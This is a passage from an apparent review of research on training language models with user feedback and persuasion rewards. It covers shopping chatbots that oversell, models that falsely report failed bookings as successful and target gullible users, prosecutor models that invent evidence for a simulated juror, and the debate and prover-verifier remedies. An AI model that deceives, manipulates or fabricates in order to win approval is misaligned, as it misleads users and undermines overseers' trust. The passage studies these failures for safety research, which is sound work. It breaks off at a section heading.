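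The index also counts a consistent bias as indifference to the truth. Suppose a model is certain that half of the products have a feature and the other half don't. If it claims the feature for all of the first half and 10% of the second, its index is about 0.10. If it starts claiming the feature for 70% of the second half, the index rises to 0.58. But the model never denies a feature it believes is present, and every false claim makes a product sound better. These chatbots may be more accurately described as knowingly overselling products than as indifferent to the truth.

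Results from *RLHS* also suggest that the models lost some ability to recognise the truth. On a test of detecting made-up information in answers, Llama 3 scored 57% before training on immediate satisfaction and 50% afterwards. This is weak evidence because the starting score was so low, and the test did not involve shopping.

The trained models could probably still read a product list, because the training was narrow and the prompt contained the facts. A more direct test would ask them about each product, with "not specified" as a third option, and check the answers against the list. If they answered correctly and still promised customers the feature, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger. Even then, the answers would be the trained model's own words, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of such words may not capture everything the model represents about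 its own uncertainty.

### A simulated customer and 200 real ones

In both papers, the feedback used in training came from a language model, which is their main limitation. They provide evidence that optimising a chatbot for a simulated customer's satisfaction leads it to make false promises. Real customers might distrust a chatbot that says every product is suitable, or check the product page before buying.

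*RLHS* compared its simulation with human judgments on ten scenarios from the training set, each judged by 30 people. The model preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about 5% of the time. Using the majority vote also hides how many individuals disagreed.

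The team then recruited 200 people in the United States to test two chatbots. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate satisfaction and the other on satisfaction after a simulated outcome. Ten people tested each chatbot in each of ten new shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the team used to measure regret.

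| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the initial ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good. Those ratings had no detectable relationship to the quality of users' purchases with the first chatbot (p = 0.47), but with the second, more satisfied users had generally made better purchases.

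The first chatbot misled real shoppers by a wide margin, and the comparison shows that the timing of the simulated feedback affected them. But no group used the starting model, so the study cannot show how much of the first chatbot's harm came from training on immediate satisfaction.

The sample of 200 is also narrower than it seems, because there were only ten scenarios and the team had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so everyone in a scenario who asked the same thing got the same answer. Participants spent no money of their own and could not look anything up elsewhere. Still, the second chatbot did better in both utility and later satisfaction across the scenarios, and the difference in utility was large.

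### Models that mislead only the users who reward it

A shopping chatbot that exaggerates to everyone is fairly easy to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to behave badly only with the people who would reward it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users who rated its answers. In each round of training, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The training method, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad, which is how users usually rate answers.

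In one task, the model tried to book a flight, hotel or restaurant with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling or heavy drinking, and the model learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had shown almost none in most of the tasks.

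In the first experiments every user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for conversations about harmful habits. The team therefore made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of their habits. A short profile described the users who rewarded good advice as independent and the others as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

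The word "gullible" in the profiles might have made users too easy to target. In a follow-up, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and to advise those who liked blue. In another version, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote later. It still learned to target users who rewarded harmful behaviour, but it often guessed wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with these users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

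Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models scored about the same as the starting model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. This is as expected, since the test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reviewing real conversations would help only if the developer read enough of them. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain no harmful ones about 13% of the time.

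The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the models' test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about its success and more often steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

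The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful answers. A booking tool that always fails is also unusual. The 2% result therefore doesn't estimate how many people are susceptible or how often a commercial chatbot would exploit them. It shows that a model may learn to exploit users who reward harmful answers even when there are few of them, if it can recognise them.

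### Why users may be easier to exploit than annotators

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who compares its answers, so it can raise its score only with answers that work on annotators in general. When users do the rating, their messages, and sometimes a stored memory of earlier chats, give the model information about the person rating it. Williams and colleagues consider this the most important difference between annotator and user feedback.

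Suppose flattery raises the rating by 2 points with 2% of people and lowers it by 1 point with everyone else. A model that cannot tell them apart would lose by flattering everyone:

0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.94

Training would therefore discourage flattery. But a model that recognises the 2% of users who like flattery can flatter only them and gain an average of 0.04 points per conversation. It doesn't need to be certain, because with these numbers flattery raises the expected score whenever the chance that the user likes it exceeds one in three.

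Users also have a personal stake in the answer. Someone who wants to hear that a risky plan is sensible may reward a model for agreeing, while an annotator with written guidelines has less reason to. Employers can show annotators the record of a failed booking, which the user never sees. User ratings are free and arrive continuously, so a developer can train on far more of them and keep training as the model changes.

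The distinction between annotators and users has exceptions. Some annotators, such as those who produced HH-RLHF, hold the conversation themselves and so reveal something about themselves to the model. Users know their own needs better than an annotator does, and they may eventually discover that a booking never existed or that a television has the wrong resolution. A rating collected then, unlike a thumbs-up given during the chat, would contain information that few annotators have.

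None of these studies trained the same model on both users' and annotators' feedback and compared how often it misled people. It is therefore plausible but untested that users create the stronger incentive to mislead. Even if they do, that would not imply that annotators' ratings are safe, because Liang and colleagues' criticism of immediate feedback applies to anyone who judges advice before seeing its result.

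### What real users' ratings reward

Developers already train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did in the 2025 GPT-4o update. Meta has published a more detailed account of its own method. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart (a "Love Reaction"). They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

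The team gave the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and left the other weights unchanged. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the three resulting models, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Love Reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. These are relative increases in a rare reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand.

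The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Optimising too hard for Love Reactions also led the model to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The researchers call this reward hacking. The Love reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users rarely like.

Han and colleagues write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but scores for both fell in their own tests, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love Reactions increased. Those scores came from reward models, and the team did not report whether users formed more false beliefs. The experiment is unusual because it used real people's reactions both to train the model and to measure the effect. It provides good evidence that training can increase users' approval by changing the tone of answers, but little evidence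 about whether it makes them less accurate.

The researchers chose Love Reactions partly because they seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot the next week. But people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it is pleasant, and this figure doesn't show which.

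Ratings on Anthropic's Claude.ai suggest that users' immediate approval can conflict with their longer-term interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

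Some users later regretted what they had done, including several who sent personal messages Claude had drafted and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". The evidence covers only users who came back and mentioned their regret, so nobody knows how common it is. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings. They did use artificial prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for harm.

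## Models trained to change a listener's mind

Some researchers train models to persuade. They assign the model a position to argue for and reward it according to how far the listener's belief moves towards that position, whether or not the position is true. Training on human approval is similar when people approve whichever answers they believe.

In approval training, developers want correct answers and use approval as a stand-in, so a convincing wrong answer is a failure. Greater persuasiveness is a success in persuasion training, because the developers want the listener convinced. A model that picks its own answer, as in the reading-comprehension experiment, can also gain approval by picking the right one, while a prosecutor with a weak case cannot switch sides. Persuasion experiments can test whether rewarding persuasion teaches a model to make things up when it is instructed to be honest.

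Small models trained to persuade a simulated listener learned to invent several times as much evidence. Choosing the replies most likely to change real listeners' minds lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Some models lost much more accuracy when told to use facts in their arguments.

Researchers have benign uses in mind for this kind of training. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) mentions counselling and public health. Its method rewards a model after each message for the change in a simulated listener's belief. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning could make a 3-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as some larger ones.

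### Prosecuting old cases before a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the prosecutor received the background of a case and a list of evidence, then argued for conviction over three rounds. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, replying after each round and giving a probability that the defendant was guilty.

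The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. The reward was:

reward = final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt + 0.1 × (score for correct formatting)

The fixed list of evidence makes fabrication fairly easy to detect. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, document or date that is neither on the list nor in the case background, the model has made it up. In an open-ended conversation, a checker would have to search outside sources for it.

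The juror began either neutral, at 50%, or stubborn, at 10%. These are the results with the stubborn juror:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

The juror began 10% sure of guilt, so the largest possible rise was 90 percentage points. The trained models left the juror about 96% sure on average. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training with the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn one. A sceptical listener who cannot check the evidence may therefore encourage a model to fabricate it.

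In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. The trained 4B model then claimed there was a note in a defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a pub, though the trial was held no later than 1913, before such video existed.

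The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", so the fabrication was unintended, unlike the persuasion. However, the set-up made lying unusually likely to succeed. The juror could not see the list of evidence and was told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". There was also no defence lawyer to object, and training with an opponent can have different results.

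A human juror would presumably have questioned the video. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds, and gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility. Invented documents and expert witnesses are such signs. The Old Bailey experiment is therefore good evidence of what a model learns from a trusting simulated listener, but not of how many people would believe the model's arguments.

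Both models also made more false claims in tasks they weren't trained on, when persuading a simulated buyer to view a house or a simulated patient to change their diet.

### Which strategies the reward favoured

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies. They considered 31 legitimate, such as logical appeal and storytelling. The 11 they considered illegitimate include fabricating evidence, distorting real evidence and "belief coercion", which means dictating the juror's probability or verdict.

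The team analysed 8,800 games played under varied instructions to find out which strategies worked. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some combinations of model and instructions are more persuasive overall, so the team subtracted both effects before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief.

Distortion, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt, and training increased the use of all three. But logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) were also associated with higher belief. Honest methods could therefore earn reward too, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

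These correlations do not prove that each strategy influenced the juror, but they fit the covariance condition from the work on sycophancy, under which optimisation increases whatever tends to accompany high reward. Fabrication may have grown so much because it had more room to grow. A prosecutor probably appeals to logic in most games already, and a case file contains a limited number of real facts.

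### Did the models recognise their own fabrications?

Wei and colleagues count a fabricated claim as hallucination if the model fails to recognise that the evidence does not support it, and as deception if the model recognises this and makes the claim anyway. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the trial up to the fabrication, and the judge then interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully.

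The models recognised some fabrications and accepted others as true, so the researchers concluded that both deception and hallucination were involved. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, probably because they were more blatant. But given the same claims, models from later in training made more mistakes, and the error rate was higher in the middle of a trial.

The test cannot cleanly separate the two explanations. A model that answers "true" mid-trial may be keeping up a false story rather than making a mistake. Because every claim in the test was false, a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also appear to have lost the ability to recognise fabrications. A model that recognises a falsehood when asked may also not have represented it as false while writing the argument.

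The models wrote out their reasoning before each argument. In a forgery case, the trained 8B model planned to present "a tape recording or a confession made under oath". A prosecutor working from the file would know which of the two it contained, so the plan looks more like a choice of what to invent than a mistake in recalling the evidence.

### Countermeasures and their cost

Stating the rules had only a modest effect. When Wei and colleagues defined all 42 strategies in the instructions and forbade the illegitimate ones, the number of illegitimate strategies per game fell by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model, before any reinforcement learning. Training the models to imitate 614 clean transcripts led to larger reductions, up to 45.1%. But the models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies once reinforcement learning began rewarding them for the juror's belief. In one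 game, the model's reasoning included the line "No false claims or misrepresentation", but its argument then quoted an invented letter.

A penalty worked better. The team kept the rules in the instructions and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate strategy that an AI auditor found in a game.

| Training | Illegitimate strategies per game | Rise in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief only, without rules | more than 25% higher | 76% (4B), 132% (8B) |
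| Rules and penalty | 56.7% lower (4B), 55.3% lower (8B) | 27.3% (4B), 26.0% (8B) |
| Rules, penalty and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% lower (4B), 60.5% lower (8B) | 31.0% (4B), 48.5% (8B) |

The models in the last row balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did on the same task. Their persuasiveness improved much less than it had with the belief reward alone. Some of the difference came from invented evidence, so a developer who wants honest persuasion might not mind the smaller gain.

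The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, which may be partly because of its size. If an invented confession raises the juror's belief from 45% to 90%, the prosecutor gains 0.45 and loses 0.30, for a net gain of 0.15. The penalty was also the same for one fabricated claim as for six. In the case of the sailor's clothes, though, a model trained with the penalty and the clean examples argued from the constable's testimony, without using the note or the video. The juror's belief still reached 82% after two rounds, and the juror voted to convict.

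The same AI model served as juror and auditor, and its verdicts both set the penalty and measured the improvement. A model being trained could in principle learn to evade detection rather than stop using the forbidden strategies. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games. Some of those games came from models trained with the penalty, but none came from the models trained on belief alone, which fabricated most often.

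The team also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used illegitimate strategies about as often as before. The penalty reduced those strategies without much improving recognition. Some of the original fabrications may have been honest mistakes, but removing the mistakes was not enough to change the behaviour.

Penalties of this kind depend on the list of evidence. Developers of a general chatbot have no complete list of the true claims it could make, so their auditor would have to check facts itself.

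### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, each of whom read two versions and chose one.

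The models then learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict what audience members thought of each version. GPT-4o checked the trained models' outputs for misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the starting model.

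| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Misleading outputs before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading outputs usually became more common, but they were rare to begin with. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training and also won more contests. The abstract also pairs results from different models, Llama's gain in votes and Qwen's increase in election disinformation.

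The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. They counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, a crude test that would count a true statistic and miss a false claim without a number.

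In the only comparison that involved people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred those of the trained Llama model 56.2% of the time. This is evidence that persuasiveness learned from a simulated audience can work on people. It is weak evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, so the participants must mostly have preferred the pitches for other reasons.

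### Political arguments with real listeners

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment with human listeners, which covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The team measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

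In part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations with real people to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). This changed the replies people saw but not the model that wrote them.

To measure accuracy, the team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims, then checked them with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

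| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

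Selecting replies that changed people's minds reduced accuracy only slightly. In the most persuasive models, a simple instruction reduced it far more, even though the instruction specified high-quality facts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell by 10 to 14 points under this instruction. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o must come from changes OpenAI made, but the details are not public, so the difference can't be attributed to a reward for persuasion or approval.

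### Whether false claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If the same rate applied to the reward model, the 1.15 extra claims it added per conversation would explain only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point gain in persuasion. So it probably also favoured replies that were persuasive in other ways.

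The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, false claims did not add to persuasiveness after controlling for the total number of claims. Still, the most persuasive conversations contained between six and seven false claims on average (29.7% of 22.1 claims), compared with about one in a typical conversation.

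In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, fabrication was one of the strategies most closely associated with success. The difference may arise because a model arguing about housing or immigration can always find another real statistic, while a prosecutor who has used up a short list of evidence can add to it only by making things up.

People may not notice when a persuader makes false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations. The models had instructions to persuade but no special training for it. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.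 The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

### Human listeners, training and prompting

The strongest evidence of fabrication comes from the experiment with the least realistic listener.

| Study | Whose beliefs or choices set the reward | Who heard the results | Source of the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror | A simulated juror | Reinforcement learning |
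| El and Zou | A simulated audience | A simulated audience, and people in one sales test | Imitation of winning messages |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model | Real people | Real people | Selection among replies |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, instruction to use facts | No reward | Real people | Prompting |

None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train a model on real people's changes of belief and then measured its accuracy. The reward model for political persuasion came closest, but it could only select among replies that an existing model already tended to write. Reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour common over many rounds, as it did with the prosecutors' fabrications. If listeners are as poor at spotting false claims as the 2026 conversations suggest, rewarding a model only for changing their beliefs would do little to discourage such claims.

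## Cases in which training on evaluators' judgments raised accuracy

Training on people's judgments has sometimes made models more truthful. The first RLHF models that OpenAI offered to customers gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In later experiments, people judged answers more accurately when two models argued for opposite sides, or when a model had been trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check. People also found more mistakes when a model pointed out possible ones.

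These results have limits. RLHF made some measures of accuracy worse. The main results of the debate experiment came from selecting persuasive arguments by existing models, not from training debaters. Training for checkable solutions required an answer key.

### Truthfulness before and after RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues tested their InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Answers had to be both true and informative, so a model could not score well by declining every question. They also measured how often the models invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the output should only contain information from the supplied text. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing the models, compared three stages of training.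 The results below combine models of three sizes.

| | GPT-3 | After imitating examples | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Outputs with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

Imitating examples did not improve scores on TruthfulQA, so the gain there seems to come from RLHF. But the models that had only imitated examples invented information least often. The RLHF models did so more than twice as often, though still less than half as often as GPT-3.

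Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF perfectly, because the middle column of OpenAI's results shows a model other than the one RLHF started from. The model in that column had gone through the examples 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. Part of the difference may therefore have existed before any reinforcement learning.

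OpenAI's contractors decided whether an output contained invented information, so any invention they missed would not be counted. TruthfulQA is less exposed to this problem because it measures whether an answer is true rather than whether someone prefers it.

The gain may have arisen because Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged what a model did not know. They suspect this also taught the models to hedge too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that pumpkins are strong magnets, while InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the result. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident false ones.

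InstructGPT still produced plausible nonsense after the training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories it attributed to "some experts" before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

RLHF initially lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation as well. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process reduced these losses without lowering contractors' opinion of the outputs. The models still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests.

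Calibration can worsen even as a model gives more true answers. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before the later stages of training, which included RLHF, and much poorer calibration afterwards. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA rose over the same stages.

Not every study has found the gain on TruthfulQA. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by about a quarter on average. Most of the drop came from the first stage, in which the models imitated the answers people had preferred, rather than from the reinforcement learning or direct preference training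 that followed.

The two studies used different models, annotators and versions of the test, so their results do not contradict each other. OpenAI had screened its contractors and given them instructions about uncertainty, while HH-RLHF was a general-purpose dataset with no particular emphasis on truth. The instructions may matter, but nobody varied them while keeping the rest of the training the same.

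### Two advisers instead of one

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used questions from QuALITY, but their judges, unlike those of Wen and colleagues, could not read the story. The judges saw a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and relied on AI models that had the whole text.

In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, replying to each other in the second and third. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge did not know whether it was right. The adviser could use 300 words per round and each debater 150, so judges read about the same amount in both conditions. A program marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges were to trust only those.

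The researchers hired 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training phase. They based the selection on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without using the correct answers. In the main test, the 21 judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

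For comparison, people who could read the text scored 89% on the collection's hard questions, and a language model with the text scored 92.5%. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy of readers, although the judges saw only the quotations that the debaters chose.

Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers counted only the decisions judges made with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions. The researchers were surprised that letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

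The design makes the single adviser look worse than an ordinary chatbot would. An adviser free to choose its answer would presumably be right most of the time, since a model with access to the story scored 92.5%. A judge who always agreed with that adviser would then do about as well as the judges of a debate. The comparison is more relevant when nobody knows whether the adviser is trying to be right, which is the case that matters for a model trained on approval.

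### What greater persuasiveness did

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates several arguments and another model picks the one most likely to convince a judge. They also had some models revise their arguments in response to criticism. Neither method used the correct answers, so the researchers were selecting only for the judge's approval.

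They ranked 20 debaters in a tournament using the same kind of score as Chatbot Arena, and computed separate scores for arguing the right side and the wrong side. When two copies of one debater meet, the difference between these scores predicts how often the judge picks the right answer. The 76% in the table corresponds to a right-side score about 200 points above the wrong-side score. This gap was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall, so judges became more accurate as debaters improved. But as the single adviser became more persuasive, its arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones, and judges became less accurate.

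These results came mainly from language-model judges, including some whose preferences were not used to select the arguments. The evidence from human judges is more limited. In a separate test with 519 decisions, they were less accurate when two less persuasive models debated. But those models were also less capable in general and debated different questions, so persuasiveness may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

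The researchers also did not train debaters with reinforcement learning, which might have uncovered tricks like the Old Bailey prosecutors' fabrications. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 Anthropic progress report on an experiment without human judges, in which training made AI debaters more convincing and AI judges more accurate.

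### Why an opponent changes the incentive

A single adviser can quote a story selectively at little risk. Suppose the adviser is defending a wrong answer, and a misleading quotation raises the chance that the judge accepts it from 40% to 60%. Using the quotation always pays. Now suppose an opponent finds the passage that exposes the quotation with probability q, and that this cuts the chance of acceptance to 20%. The debater's chance of winning with the quotation is then:

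0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

This exceeds 40% only if q is below one half. A more skilful opponent finds the passage more often, so an improvement in skill that makes a single adviser more dangerous can make a dishonest debater less successful.

Debate also fixes the total amount of approval, whereas an adviser working alone can gain approval for every answer it gives. One side wins each debate, so if two copies of a model become equally persuasive, each wins half the time on average. A model can gain only by doing better than its opponent, and if the truth is easier to defend, the side with the right answer will usually have the advantage.

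The human judges' mistakes fit this account. Khan and colleagues read all 161. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to draw out evidence that the adviser was leaving out. In 67% of the mistakes in debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, so the other debater did not face an effective opponent.

Whether truth has an advantage depends on the evidence available. When the researchers removed the quotations, language-model judges became less accurate, because a debater could invent events that the judge couldn't check. Accuracy rose when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and much of the benefit came from the program that checked the quotations. A debate about a scientific question would need another form of evidence that a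 judge could trust.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Kirchner and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people did not help judges answer hard reading questions in limited time. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between people worked better than a single adviser, but Khan and colleagues report that Michael's team found no benefit when language models debated. Judges in the 2024 experiment were most accurate with the strongest debaters, so it may have succeeded because it used stronger models and selected better arguments.

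### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted models to write mathematics solutions that people could easily check. They began by rewarding a GPT-4-family model only for correct final answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, answered each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The model became right more often without seeming right, which is the reverse of the failure in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

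Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had received about a thousandth of the prover's initial training computation. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned from an answer key to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly.

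The sneaky prover's solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that had worked before tended to stop working. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that convinced the verifier.

To test whether this helped people, the team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. The paper's charts show people's accuracy without exact percentages, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives some approximate figures.

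| How the model had learned | Model's own accuracy | People judging its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written mathematics | Lowest | Accurate |
| Reward for correct answers only | Highest | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful role in the game | About half of the possible gain | As accurate as at the start |

The contractors had taken no part in training, so what the prover learned from a small model carried over to people. But the time limit was strict and the problems were easy. An evaluator with ten minutes might have judged the less readable solutions correctly.

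### Deliberately misleading solutions

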